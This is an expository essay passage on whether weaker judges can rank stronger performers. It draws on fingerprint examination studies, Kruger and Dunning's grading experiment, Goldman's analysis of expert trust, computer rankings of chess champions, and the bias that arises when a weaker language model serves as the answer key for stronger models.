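*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) argues that such studies do not yet establish how reliable fingerprint examination is in practice. Participants know that they are being tested, which may make them more cautious, and they often receive clearer prints than those from crime scenes. The usual procedure also lets examiners decide how many matching features are enough, so a measured error rate does not describe any defined method.

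Black-box studies also usually don't include novices. Robson and colleagues explain why this matters using commercial proficiency tests. Professionals did extremely well on these tests, but people with no fingerprint experience later got many of the same cases right. A judge's high score is evidence of expertise only if weaker judges score lower on the same items.

### Inconclusive answers

The examiners in Robson's experiment accepted 12% of different-finger pairs as matches, about a hundred times the rate in the 2011 black-box study. Robson's pairs were very hard and the examiners had little time. They also had to choose between "same" and "different". In casework and in black-box studies, examiners can answer "inconclusive" or decide that a latent is not good enough to compare, and neither response counts as a false match or a wrong exclusion.

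Researchers disagree about how to count answers that give no definite verdict. In the 2025 study, 12.9% of responses to different-finger pairs were "inconclusive" and 17.2% were "no value", meaning the latent print was unusable. Counting only definite verdicts raises the false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.29%, and the rate of wrong exclusions for same-finger pairs from 4.2% to 6.3%. In *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, Kukucka (2022) criticizes a study of handwriting examiners because the researchers called inconclusive answers neither correct nor incorrect but kept them in the total, which in effect treated them as correct. Without them, that study's false-positive rate rises from 3.1% to 3.6%.

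Whether experts or novices score higher can even depend on the scoring rule. Robson and colleagues discuss another handwriting study, in which professionals were right 73% of the time, wrong 4% and undecided 23%. Novices were right 80% of the time, wrong 12% and undecided 8%. Novices score higher on the share of all answers that were correct. If only definite verdicts count, professionals score higher, by 95% to 87%. If an undecided answer counts as half right, the two groups are nearly equal, at 84.5% for professionals and 84% for novices.

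The handwriting researchers concluded that part of expertise is knowing when the evidence is insufficient. Robson and colleagues reply that novices would probably also say "inconclusive" more often if told to answer only when very confident, so professionals and novices may differ in their willingness to commit rather than in skill. The totals fit either explanation. To distinguish between them, researchers would have to check whether the professionals' undecided answers fall on the pairs they would otherwise get wrong.

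An "inconclusive" decision can't be checked against ground truth, because researchers know which finger left a print but not whether the print contains enough information to identify the finger. The best available standard is what other examiners decide, and they often disagree. In 23% of decisions on same-finger pairs in the 2011 study, the examiner did not declare a match even though at least one other examiner had correctly matched the same pair. Individual examiners reached a definite verdict on between 15% and 64% of the same-finger pairs they saw.

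Robson and colleagues recommend asking two questions: whether the prints come from the same finger, with no option to abstain, and whether the evidence is sufficient to report a conclusion. The first answer makes it possible to measure discriminability fairly, and the second shows how cautious the judge is.

### What else the examiner knows

Examiners' verdicts can also depend on information unrelated to the prints. Thompson and Tangen note that several studies have found such effects from details about the suspect or from police suspicions. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* warns that a candidate's rank and similarity score in a database search may also sway examiners, who may pay less attention to lower-ranked candidates if the top one is nearly always right.

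This can happen, for example, when the criterion shifts. Suppose an examiner with the average performance in Robson's experiment hears that the suspect has confessed, and lowers the criterion for "same" by half a standard deviation. Hits rise from 77% to 89%, but false alarms rise from 12% to 25%. The examiner was 6.5 times as likely to say "same" of a same-finger pair as of a different-finger pair, and is now only 3.6 times as likely. A "same" verdict is therefore weaker evidence, although the examiner can distinguish the two kinds of pair as well as before. A court that hears about both the confession and the match may also count the confession twice.

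*Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* argues that forensic examiners should not adjust their threshold to the rest of the evidence, although the theory recommends this for a judge who makes the final decision. Examiners depend on police and prosecutors for what they know about the case, which may be incomplete or slanted, and weighing the whole case is not their job. The paper argues that examiners who adjust their threshold anyway should at least disclose it. It also acknowledges that little is known about how examiners set their thresholds in real cases.

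The same influence affects verification. A second examiner who knows that a colleague has declared a match has a reason to expect one, so the two verdicts are no longer independent. Ulery and colleagues recommend giving verifiers a mixture of matches, exclusions and inconclusive cases, because a verifier who receives only matches can guess the first verdict. Quigley-McBride and Blackall point out that existing standards accept both blind and open verification.

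## Novices judging people more skilled than they are

The novices in the fingerprint experiments had to judge the prints themselves. Someone choosing a doctor or a lawyer has the seemingly easier task of deciding whose judgement to trust. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether people can do this without having the skill themselves.

In Plato's *Charmides*, a dialogue from the fourth century BC, Critias proposes that there is a general knowledge of what people know and do not know. Socrates argues that someone with only this knowledge could not tell a real doctor from an impostor. Medicine differs from other kinds of knowledge by its subject, health and disease, so an examiner must judge whether what the doctor says about health and disease is true and whether the treatment is right. Socrates concludes that only another doctor can do this.

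Patients can judge a doctor by whether they get better and by what other doctors think. The argument leaves out this evidence because it is based on the assumption that the examiner has to check the doctor's reasoning.

### Five kinds of evidence

*Experts* (Goldman, 2001) considers a layperson who hears two supposed experts contradict each other and cannot learn the subject in time to decide between them. Goldman argues that novices can have good grounds for thinking that one expert has better reasons than the other, even if they do not know or understand those reasons. The grounds may come from the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, or the experts' credentials, interests or track records. Goldman is replying to the philosopher John Hardwig, who had described a layperson's trust in experts as blind.

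Novices have difficulty using experts' arguments directly to judge them. Many of an expert's statements are "esoteric", meaning the novice can't tell whether they are true, and the novice can't easily judge how strongly they support the conclusion either. However, a novice can watch the experts debate. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other has none, Goldman takes this as an inconclusive sign that the first knows more. Even then, the novice has to recognise whether a reply really answers the objection, which takes some understanding of the subject. Goldman also warns that a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

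Counting the experts on each side requires less understanding, but the novice has to know how they reached their opinions. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. When two experts believe a claim, the novice should multiply the odds that it is true by

[P(first believes it, if true) / P(first believes it, if false)] × [P(second agrees with the first, if true) / P(second agrees with the first, if false)]

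Suppose each expert would believe a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. The first expert's belief multiplies the odds by 4, so a novice who started at 50% should move to 80%. If a second expert investigated independently and also believes the claim, the odds go up by another factor of 4, and the novice should be 94% sure. But a follower who believes whatever the first expert believes is just as likely to agree with that expert when the claim is false as when it is true. The follower's agreement doesn't change the odds, so the novice should stay at 80%, however many such followers there are.

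Credentials have a similar weakness. Goldman treats a degree as a form of agreement, because it shows that established experts think the holder has mastered what they consider essential. A novice who cannot judge the holder usually cannot judge those experts either, and a whole profession may have impressive qualifications but little expertise.

An expert's interests are easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared to 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may choose to sponsor studies of drugs they expect to do well, which could explain part of the gap. A reader can take sponsorship into account without knowing anything about cancer. But knowing an expert's interests only gives a reason to trust that expert less, and it doesn't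 help if both experts have something to gain or the whole field shares a bias.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Novices can check some answers they could not have worked out themselves, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and obvious later. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who has no idea what is wrong with the engine can see that it runs after the mechanic has repaired it. Repeated success at such tasks is unlikely to be luck, because there are so many wrong answers to choose from.

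Of the five kinds of evidence, only interests and track records require no knowledge of the subject, and only track records show who tends to be right. Socrates' patients can use track records if they compare treated people with untreated ones, since many illnesses pass without a doctor. Track records can also support the other kinds of evidence. Once novices have verified a few experts by their results, they have some reason to trust the people those experts train or recommend.

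But a track record is often unavailable. Jurors, for example, cannot investigate how often each expert witness has been right. In some fields the outcome takes decades to appear, and in others it never becomes obvious to outsiders. The novice then has to judge the work itself.

### Grading other people's grammar

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) measured how well people judge others more skilled than themselves. In their third study, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question test of English grammar. Four to six weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter came back. Each looked at five other students' tests and estimated how many questions each of those students had answered correctly. The scores on the five tests had the same average and spread as those of the whole group, so the weak students were mostly grading people better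 than themselves.

Kruger and Dunning calculated the correlation between each grader's grades and the true scores. It averaged 0.37 for the weak students and 0.66 for the strong ones. If grades and scores roughly follow a normal distribution, a weak student would put two tests in the right order about 62% of the time and a strong student about 73%. Over the five tests, the weak students' grades were off by a total of 17.4 questions and the strong students' by 9.2, or about 3.5 and 1.8 per test. The weak students could recognise better work to some extent, but one of them alone could not reliably tell which of two classmates knew more grammar.

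The researchers then showed the graders their own tests again and asked them to reassess themselves. Before grading five classmates' answers, the weak students thought on average that they had done better than 61% of the class, when the true figure was 10%. Afterwards they said 65%, not a significant change. The strong students raised their estimate from 70% to 80%, closer to the true 89%. They had been right about their own scores but had assumed other people found the questions equally easy.

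Kruger and Dunning explain both results by saying that the skills needed to produce a correct answer are often the same as those needed to recognise one. They tested this in a fourth study, in which 140 students tried ten logic problems and half of them then spent about ten minutes learning how to solve such problems. Among students who had scored in the bottom quarter, those who were trained correctly judged whether their own answers were right on an average of 9.3 of the ten problems, compared with 3.5 for those who were not. Training a judge may therefore be quick when the task has a simple rule, but the experiment did not test whether the trained students also became better at grading other people.

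A grammar test is especially hard for a novice to judge, because marking someone's answer means answering the same question. In other tasks, judging can be much easier than doing. David Dunning's review chapter *The Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes an experiment with Boggle, a puzzle in which players search a grid of letters for words. After three puzzles, people thought they had missed 18 words on average, but they had missed 154. Unlike the grammar students, they lowered their opinion of their ability once they saw the words they had missed. Finding a word in the grid is difficult, but anyone can check it once they have seen it, whereas a weak student who sees a better answer to a grammar question may think it is a mistake.

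Dunning has since argued that this is a general obstacle to recognising talent. In the abstract of a talk, he calls it the "predicament of the flawed evaluator" and says that people often fail to notice high competence or genius in those around them. If a judge treats every departure from their own opinion as an error, the most knowledgeable people may look no better to them than anyone else who disagrees.

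### The statistical objections

Kruger and Dunning's paper is better known for the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who do badly tend to overestimate themselves. Critics argue that much of this effect is a statistical artefact. Scientific American explains that people in the bottom quarter of a test outperform only 12.5% of their peers on average, so if they guess that they outperform 62%, they are wrong by 49.5 percentage points. If everyone guessed 62% regardless of ability, the top quarter would also appear to underestimate themselves by 25.5 points, even though nobody had more insight than anyone else.

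Another problem is regression to the mean. Test scores are partly luck, and the people with the lowest scores include many who were unlucky. Their self-ratings will look inflated even if they are fair estimates of their usual performance. *Skill and self-knowledge* describes a study that avoided this error by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. The less skilled participants still overestimated themselves more, but the researchers attributed this almost entirely to the participants' performance scores, and little or not at all to an inability to judge their own work.

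The argument about self-assessment continues. Dunning replies in his chapter that correcting for unreliable test scores makes little difference, and that people did not judge themselves more accurately when offered up to $100 for doing so. In an interview with Powell, *David Dunning* (2024), he adds that the critics concentrate on the first two of the four original studies.

It does not affect the finding about grading, which compares the students' grades with other people's actual scores, not with their opinions of themselves. Luck probably did put a few average students into the weak and strong groups, but this would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it really is. A more serious limitation is that only 36 people took part, each grading five tests, and the difference between the two correlations was only just significant at the 5% level. The finding that weak students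 did not revise their self-ratings is even less secure, because 17 people are too few to rule out a modest change.

### Noticing a difference and preferring the better option

A judge who does not know which features indicate quality can notice a real difference between two pieces of work and still prefer the worse one.

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) separately measured whether people noticed a difference between answers and which answers they preferred. A lawyer and the language model GPT-4o each answered 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law in the UK. In the first experiment, 50 people read nine answers from each source without knowing which was which, and rated how confident they would feel acting on the advice. On a scale from 1 to 9, their ratings averaged 7.23 for the model and 6.74 for the lawyers. A second experiment with 78 new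 people gave a similar result, 7.08 against 6.82. When the researchers told another 50 people where each answer came from, the ratings for the two sources did not differ significantly.

In the last experiment, 110 other people rated how likely each answer was to come from a lawyer. The area under their ROC curve averaged 0.59, equivalent to picking the lawyer's answer from a pair 59% of the time, or a d' of about 0.3. They could therefore tell the lawyers' answers from the model's only slightly better than by guessing. Since different people took part in each experiment, the results do not show that anyone recognised the model's advice and preferred it anyway.

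These results also don't show that the preference was mistaken, because the researchers did not check whether the advice was correct. The model and the lawyers sometimes disagreed. When someone asked about a council that had rejected their metal fence, the model advised them to comply. The lawyer replied that a fence within the height limits normally needs no planning permission, and that the rules do not restrict its colour or material outside protected areas. A reader who does not know planning law can judge such answers by little except the writing. The model's answers were shorter, averaging 124 words against the lawyers' 170, and used more complex language. Schneiders and colleagues suggest readers may have mistaken that complexity for quality. The lawyers were also writing one-paragraph summaries, which they rarely do for clients. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the preference and the 59%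 may not hold for current models.

Student ratings of teachers provide a better test, because researchers can find out later how much the students learned. *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Carrell and West, 2010) studied more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy assigns students to professors at random, gives everyone in a course the same exam, and requires follow-on courses, so the study could compare how a professor's students did in the introductory course with how they did in the next one. The results were clearest in calculus, where professors whose students did well in the introductory course received higher ratings, but those students tended to do worse in later courses. Professors who prepared their students better for later courses received lower ratings.

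Carrell and West suggest that some professors may have taught closely to the exam, while others taught a deeper understanding that only became useful later. The ratings rose with results in the current course, but someone who used them to choose the professor with the most lasting benefit would tend to choose wrongly.

Students can even misjudge their learning right after a class. In *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned Harvard physics students to one of two versions of the same lesson. One group listened to a polished lecture, and the other worked through the problems in small groups before the instructor explained them. The groups swapped methods for a second topic. Students scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the lesson with group work, but felt they had learned less. The researchers think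 students took the effort of solving problems as a sign of poor learning, and the smoothness of the lecture as a sign of understanding.

Judges with sharper perception make this kind of error more often. Suppose a judge can tell two lessons apart by their smoothness with a d' of 1 and always prefers the one that seems smoother, but the smoother lesson is worse. The judge will pick the better lesson only 24% of the time. With a d' of 2, this falls to 8%. Nine judges with a d' of 1 and independent errors, combining their impressions optimally, would pick it less than 2% of the time. An observer could easily mistake this consistency for accuracy. To discover the mistake, the judges would need some cases with a known outcome, such as the students' grades in the next course.

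## A chess program ranking champions stronger than itself

Track records cannot be used to compare chess players who never met. José Raúl Capablanca lost the world championship in 1927 and Garry Kasparov won it in 1985, so they never played each other. Guid and Bratko's 2006 paper *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions* compared fourteen champions by the quality of their moves instead.

Two computer scientists from the University of Ljubljana used a program called Crafty to rank chess champions. Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than many of the champions. (A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about three quarters of the points.) Many chess players thought the comparison absurd, and the argument that followed is one of the most detailed about whether a weaker judge can rank stronger players.

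### How Crafty scored the champions

Guid and Bratko took 1,397 games from world championship matches since 1886, with more than 37,000 positions. They began at the twelfth move, because recent champions know far more about openings than early ones did. In each position, Crafty searched 12 plies ahead, or 13 in the endgame (a ply is one move by one player), and estimated in pawns how good the position would be after each move. A player's loss on a move was the difference between Crafty's estimates for its own first choice and for the move played. They left out positions where one side would be ahead by more than two pawns whichever of the two moves was played, since a winning player often chooses a safe move over the best one.

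Capablanca came first, with an average loss of 0.101 pawns per move, followed by Vladimir Kramnik (0.106), Anatoly Karpov (0.128) and Kasparov (0.129). Wilhelm Steinitz, the first champion, came last with 0.230. The figures measure only how far a player's moves are from Crafty's choices, so Crafty's own loss is zero by definition. They don't show that Crafty could be expected to gain a pawn on Kasparov every eight moves, as one reader concluded.

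As a check, Guid and Bratko compared the two players' average losses in each game with the result and found a correlation of 0.89. Crafty's evaluations therefore usually identified the better player in a single game. Ranking champions of different eras is harder because they faced different positions.

### Why a weaker judge could be enough

Crafty was unreliable on single moves. Guid (2010), in *Search and Knowledge for Human and Machine Problem Solving*, gives an example from Mikhail Tal's 1961 match against Mikhail Botvinnik. Crafty chose other moves at every search depth from 2 to 11 plies, and chose Tal's move only at 12. Its estimate of the position changed by 1.4 pawns as the depth increased.

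Guid and Bratko answered their critics with a simple model in which every position has one best move and n inferior ones. The player finds the best move with probability p, and the program finds it with probability c. When either misses it, each inferior move is equally likely to be chosen, and the player's errors are independent of the program's.

The program marks a move as correct whenever it would have chosen the same one. This can happen because both find the best move, with probability pc. It can also happen because both go wrong, with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), and pick the same inferior move, which has a chance of 1 in n. The player's measured score is therefore

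pc + (1 − p)(1 − c)/n

If a program finds the best move 70% of the time in positions with ten inferior moves, players whose true accuracy is 90%, 80% and 70% get measured scores of 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9%. All three scores are far too low, but they rank the players correctly. The third player gets no advantage from being exactly as strong as the program.

Collecting the terms that contain p shows why:

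score = (1 − c)/n + p × [c − (1 − c)/n]

The expression in square brackets is the slope, or how much the score rises as the player's accuracy rises. Here it is 0.7 − 0.03 = 0.67, so players who are 10 points apart in accuracy end up 6.7 points apart in score. The order survives as long as the slope is positive, which requires nc > 1 − c, or

c > 1/(n + 1)

The right-hand side is the chance of picking the best move at random. With ten inferior moves it is about 9%, so a program that found the best move 10% of the time would still rank the players correctly, given enough positions. Haworth (2007) points out in *Gentlemen, Stop Your Engines!* that a program below this threshold would rank them in reverse order.

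An evaluator may need a very large number of positions to tell two players apart. To have an 80% chance of showing that the 90% player is better than the 80% player, using a one-sided 5% test, a perfect judge would need about 155 positions from each player. A judge with c = 0.7 would need about 660 from each, and one with c = 0.2 would need nearly 13,000.

The model also depends on the players' errors being independent of the program's. Suppose instead that all three players make mistakes only in positions where the program does too, but never choose the same wrong move as the program. Each player then agrees with the program only in the 70% of positions where the program is right, so all three score 70% and the program cannot tell them apart. If they sometimes chose the program's wrong move, the weakest player would come first. Some overlap is likely in real chess, because positions that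 require long calculation are hard for both people and programs. Analysing more games does not remove the bias this overlap causes.

The actual study measured the size of each loss instead of counting matching moves, but it needed a similar assumption. Guid argues that Crafty does not have to be accurate if its errors affect every champion equally. If it overstated every champion's loss by the same amount, their ranking would stay the same.

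### Riis's objection

Søren Riis, a computer scientist at Queen Mary University of London who had played competitive chess, argued in *Computer analysis of world champions* (2006) that Crafty was not equally unfair to all players. He reasoned that if Crafty ranked chess programs, it would have to put itself first. Because a stronger program is less likely to play like Crafty, Crafty would tend to rank the programs rated above 2700 in reverse order of strength.

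Riis argues that the study ranked the champions by how closely their style resembled Crafty's. Capablanca played simple chess that Crafty could follow, while many of Kasparov's ideas were too deep for it. In a 2001 game against Nigel Short, Kasparov played a bishop move that Riis calls crushing and possibly the only way to win. Crafty, searching 12 plies, marked the move down by more than two pawns and did not rank it among its twenty best. It also deducted 0.41 pawns for a rook move Bobby Fischer played against Bent Larsen, although only that move led to a clear win.

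Riis thought a stronger program would not solve the problem, because it would still favour safe players over attacking ones and make Capablanca look much better than Tal. Riis also doubted that a perfect standard exists. With perfect play, every position is a win for one side or a draw, and in a drawn position all the moves that keep the draw are equally good against a perfect opponent. Against a human, the best of those moves is the one most likely to provoke a mistake, which depends on the opponent. The program may therefore penalise a champion for deliberately complicating a level position, even if the move wins the game.

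The two examples show that Crafty could be badly wrong about a brilliant move, but they don't show how often this happened. Neither comes from a world championship match, so neither was in the data. A false penalty of two pawns adds only 0.002 to an average over a thousand moves. For such mistakes to explain the whole gap between Kasparov and Capablanca, Crafty would have had to make about 14 in every thousand of Kasparov's moves and none in Capablanca's. But many smaller penalties could have the same effect and would be harder to notice.

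In the original study, Guid and Bratko also had Crafty analyse five strong programs, including Deep Blue and Hydra, in their matches against leading human players. The programs' average losses ranged from 0.062 to 0.090 pawns, all lower than Capablanca's 0.101. If Crafty marked players down for being stronger than itself, these programs should have scored badly. But they may have done well because chess programs of that time worked in similar ways and chose similar moves. Each played only four to eight games, which is too few to test whether Crafty would rank the five correctly.

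### Other depths and other programs

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) tested whether the ranking depended on how well Crafty played. They repeated the analysis at every depth from 2 to 12 plies, in effect using eleven evaluators of very different strength. At almost every depth, eight of the champions stayed in the same order: Capablanca, Kramnik, Karpov, Kasparov, Tigran Petrosian, Botvinnik, Max Euwe and Steinitz. They also drew 100 random sets of 500 positions for each player. Capablanca had the lowest loss in 95% of the combinations of set and depth.

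Many of the other differences were too small to trust. Of the 91 pairs of champions, 48 differed significantly at the 5% level after correction for the number of comparisons. Capablanca differed from all thirteen others, but Karpov and Kasparov each differed from only two of the champions below them. Fischer's place was especially uncertain because the title matches included only about 600 of Fischer's positions, compared with more than 5,000 of Karpov's. Fischer was eighth in the 2006 ranking but fell to eleventh when Guid limited Crafty to 12 plies in the endgame as well.

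In *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess*, Guid and Bratko describe a 2011 study that used three programs stronger than Crafty as judges: Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. They gave each program at least 1,000 positions from Capablanca, Euwe and Steinitz, and more than 20,000 from the other champions as a group. At every search depth, all three programs ranked Capablanca first, the group second, Euwe third and Steinitz last.

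Guid and Bratko then had Rybka 3 analyse all fourteen champions. As with Crafty, Capablanca came first and Kramnik second, and Petrosian, Botvinnik, Euwe and Steinitz followed in that order. But Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov at almost every search depth, while Crafty had always ranked Karpov higher. Fischer also did much better with Rybka 3 than with Crafty. Guid and Bratko concluded that a program's style may affect the ranking, but only to a limited extent.

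These results answer part of Riis's objection. Crafty's modest strength does not explain why Capablanca came first and Steinitz last, since much weaker and much stronger judges produced the same first and last places. A quirk unique to Crafty is also unlikely to be responsible.

The agreement across depths is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Crafty uses the same rules to evaluate a position whether it searches 2 plies or 12. If those rules undervalue attacking play, they may do so at every depth. Guid found no sign that Crafty's errors favoured any champion, but that check treated Crafty's own 12-ply scores as correct.

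Agreement between different programs is better evidence, but they are not fully independent either. Haworth, Biswas and Regan, in *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, note that chess programs tend to make the same mistakes. Rybka may also have been related to Crafty. In June 2011, the International Computer Games Association banned Rybka from its championships after finding that it plagiarised Crafty and another program, Fruit, according to van den Herik, Plaat and colleagues in *Plagiarism in Game Programming Competitions*. That doesn't prove that Rybka 3 judged positions as Crafty did, and the losses it measured were quite different in size. But its agreement with Crafty should count for less than agreement from a program written separately.

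The new results also cannot refute Riis's claim that every program would favour safe players. Riis had predicted that Capablanca would still look much better than Tal if a stronger program judged them, so both sides expected Capablanca to come first under Rybka 3.

In *Chess Performance Benchmarking*, Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta took a similar view of the first replies. They pointed out that the method measures differences from the program, which may be the program's errors instead of the player's. Because the ranking varied with depth, they saw no reason to treat the 12-ply version as definitive, although the positions of the players at the top and bottom seemed established. They thought the ranking might be nearly correct, but that the evidence supported only some of the pairwise comparisons, and with lower confidence.

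Two of these critics later became more favourable. In 2015, Haworth and colleagues examined how average losses measured by the program Stockfish level off as it searches deeper. They concluded that the results supported Guid and Bratko, and that even Crafty's fairly shallow search was enough to rank the champions accurately, though not to measure their strength.

### Capablanca's simple positions

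A player who avoids complications has fewer chances to go wrong. Guid and Bratko therefore estimated each position's complexity from how Crafty's choice of best move changed as it searched deeper. Each time the choice changed, they added the difference in value between the new best move and the second best to the position's complexity score. The champions' average loss rose with this score, so it captured some of the difficulty.

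Capablanca's positions were the simplest, and Steinitz's and Tal's were the most complex. The researchers then calculated what each champion's average loss would have been if he had faced the same mix of simple and complex positions as Capablanca or Tal. The table shows these losses, in pawns per move, for eight of the fourteen champions.

| Champion | Average complexity | Actual loss | Loss with Capablanca's mix | Loss with Tal's mix |
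|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.275 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| Kramnik | 0.323 | 0.106 | 0.099 | 0.109 |
| Karpov | 0.309 | 0.128 | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Kasparov | 0.319 | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.133 |
| Fischer | 0.380 | 0.138 | 0.133 | 0.137 |
| Tal | 0.403 | 0.149 | 0.140 | 0.149 |
| Euwe | 0.355 | 0.178 | 0.166 | 0.183 |
| Steinitz | 0.410 | 0.230 | 0.211 | 0.228 |

Kramnik overtakes Capablanca with either mix, so Capablanca's first place depends on the easier positions. Capablanca is still a clear second, which suggests that simple positions explain only part of his good result. With Tal's mix, Kasparov also moves just ahead of Karpov.

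The correction has the same weakness as the ranking because it also depends on Crafty's analysis to identify complex positions. If Crafty misses a deep idea at every search depth, its choice of move may never change, and a very difficult position then counts as simple. Haworth objects that the score also gives a player full credit for a forced move, which is no evidence of skill. Haworth and colleagues add that average losses are larger when one side already has an advantage, and recommend rescaling all results of this kind.

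A later ranking used Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any champion. *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves* (Friedel, 2017) reports that the French computer scientist Jean-Marc Alliot ran Stockfish on 26,000 games played by world champions. Alliot used the results to predict how the champions would have scored against each other in their best years. For champions who did play each other, his predictions matched the results better than predictions from ratings did, according to *When artificial intelligence evaluates chess champions*, a statement from CNRS, the French national research organisation.

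Magnus Carlsen, who became champion after the period Guid and Bratko studied, came first in Alliot's ranking, followed by Kramnik, Fischer and Kasparov. Karpov was ninth. The Stockfish ranking thus matched Rybka 3's on both points where Rybka 3's had differed from Crafty's, placing Kasparov ahead of Karpov and Fischer higher than Crafty's ranking had. Capablanca is not among the ten champions in the table that Friedel reproduces. But Alliot analysed whole careers instead of title matches and used a different statistical method, so Capablanca's lower place may not be due to Stockfish's greater strength.

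## Marking a stronger model with a weaker model's answers

Guid and Bratko's argument that a weaker program can rank stronger players assumes that the program's errors are unrelated to the players'. Developers of language models often need the same assumption when they use an older model to mark a newer one. Expert answers are slow and expensive to collect, so they use the older model's answers as the key and score the newer model by how often it agrees. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) worked out what happens to this score when the two models make the same mistakes, and how much a small number of expert answers can help.

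### Judge bias and agreement

Dorner and colleagues define judge bias as the score a judge gives a model minus the model's true score. If the judge wrongly accepts 8% of all the model's answers and wrongly rejects 3%, the bias is +5 percentage points. Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge's verdict is correct, here 89%. A judge with the same bias for every model will still rank them correctly, but high agreement does not guarantee that the bias is the same.

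If agreement is 84% for every model, the judge's errors could raise one model's score by as much as 16 points and lower another's by as much as 16. Without knowing more, an evaluator could trust the ranking only for models whose true scores differ by more than 32 points. The leading models usually differ by a few points, and separating two models that are two points apart would require agreement above 99%.

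GPT-4 answers 84% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Dorner and colleagues created two fictitious models by correcting enough of Claude Sonnet's wrong answers to raise its score by 5 and 10 points. They then ranked GPT-4, Claude Sonnet, the two improved versions and the true answers, using GPT-4's answers as the key. This reversed the correct order, putting GPT-4 first and the true answers last. On the corrected questions, GPT-4 must have given Claude's wrong answer more often than the right one, so the corrections lowered the measured score.

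Dorner and colleagues also ran a test with real models, using Llama 3 70B, which gets 79% of the questions right, to rank the ten best models on a public leaderboard from July 2024. The models' order changed considerably but did not reverse. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, and otherwise picked a wrong answer at random, kept the same ten models almost perfectly in order.

### Why the better model can score lower

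The reversal is easiest to see on a test with 100 yes/no questions. Suppose the judge gets 70 right. Models A and B get those same 70 right, and their true scores are 80 and 90.

| Questions | Judge | Model A | Model B | Agrees with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | right | right | both |
| 10 | wrong | right | right | neither |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right | A only |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | both |

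Marked with the judge's answers, A scores 90 and B scores 80. The same happens with any numbers. When the judge is wrong on a yes/no question, a model agrees with it only by being wrong too. If the judge's accuracy is x, a model with true accuracy b that is right wherever the judge is therefore scores

x + (1 − b)

Every additional right answer lowers the score. A perfect model would get 70%, and a longer test would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong ranking.

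Now suppose the errors are independent. The chess formula, with a single inferior move, then gives the model's score as

xb + (1 − x)(1 − b)

A gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%, and B gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66%, so this time the judge correctly ranks B above A. The judge's accuracy is 70% in both calculations, so the ranking changes only because its errors overlap differently with the models' errors.

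Questions that A and B answer the same way cannot affect which ranks higher. If B is right on all the others, it ranks higher when the judge is right on more than half of them. The judge can be far less accurate on these disputed questions than it is overall, because they are often the hard ones.

A stronger model does not get everything right that a weaker model does, but earlier research on classifiers, cited by Dorner and colleagues, suggests that it gets most of it right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the resulting bias on a public leaderboard. They compared how 71 models answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choices among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. At the 60% rate, A and B in the example would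 score 82% and 76%, so four options shrink the reversal but do not remove it.

Kim and colleagues then used individual models as the answer key. Each one overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This is the bias that Riis suspected in Crafty, although it does not always reverse the models' ranking.

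### How many expert answers a judge can save

An evaluator can correct the bias by having experts check some of the answers. Suppose a judge accepts 86% of a model's answers to 10,000 questions. The judge also accepts 170 of 200 other answers, but experts find that only 160 of those 200 are right. The judge overestimated the model's accuracy by five percentage points on these, so the evaluator lowers the estimate from 86% to 81%. Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference.

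The correction removes the bias on average, but it rests on only 200 answers, and a million more verdicts from the judge would not make it more precise. Dorner and colleagues calculate how many expert-checked answers the judge is worth. With the best weighting of the two sources and unlimited verdicts, the judge in effect multiplies the number of expert checks by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. They prove that no other unbiased method using the same data can do better, unless it models how the judge's errors depend on the question.

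Their main theorem is that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers. The multiplier is then at most 2, so using the judge can save at most half of the expert checks.

The reason is that a judge who accepted every answer would be correct as often as the model is. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. Of the judges that are correct on 90% of the answers, the most useful rejects all 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones, so half of its rejections are mistakes. Then ρ² is 0.44 and the multiplier is 1.8, so 200 expert checks are as informative as 360 would be without the judge.

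Shared errors reduce the gain further. On a yes/no test, if the model correctly answers every question that the judge does, the multiplier is at most 1.125. For model B and the judge with 70% accuracy, it is 1.03. If their errors were independent, it would still be only 1.07. The judge would then rank the models correctly without any expert checks, but an evaluator cannot know that the errors are independent without checking some answers.

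In experiments with models from 2023 and 2024, Dorner and colleagues found multipliers below 2 in nearly every case, often well below. The clear exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the probability a judge assigned to each answer instead of a yes or no helped somewhat, but did not raise the multiplier above 2 for a model stronger than the judge.

### When the limit does not apply

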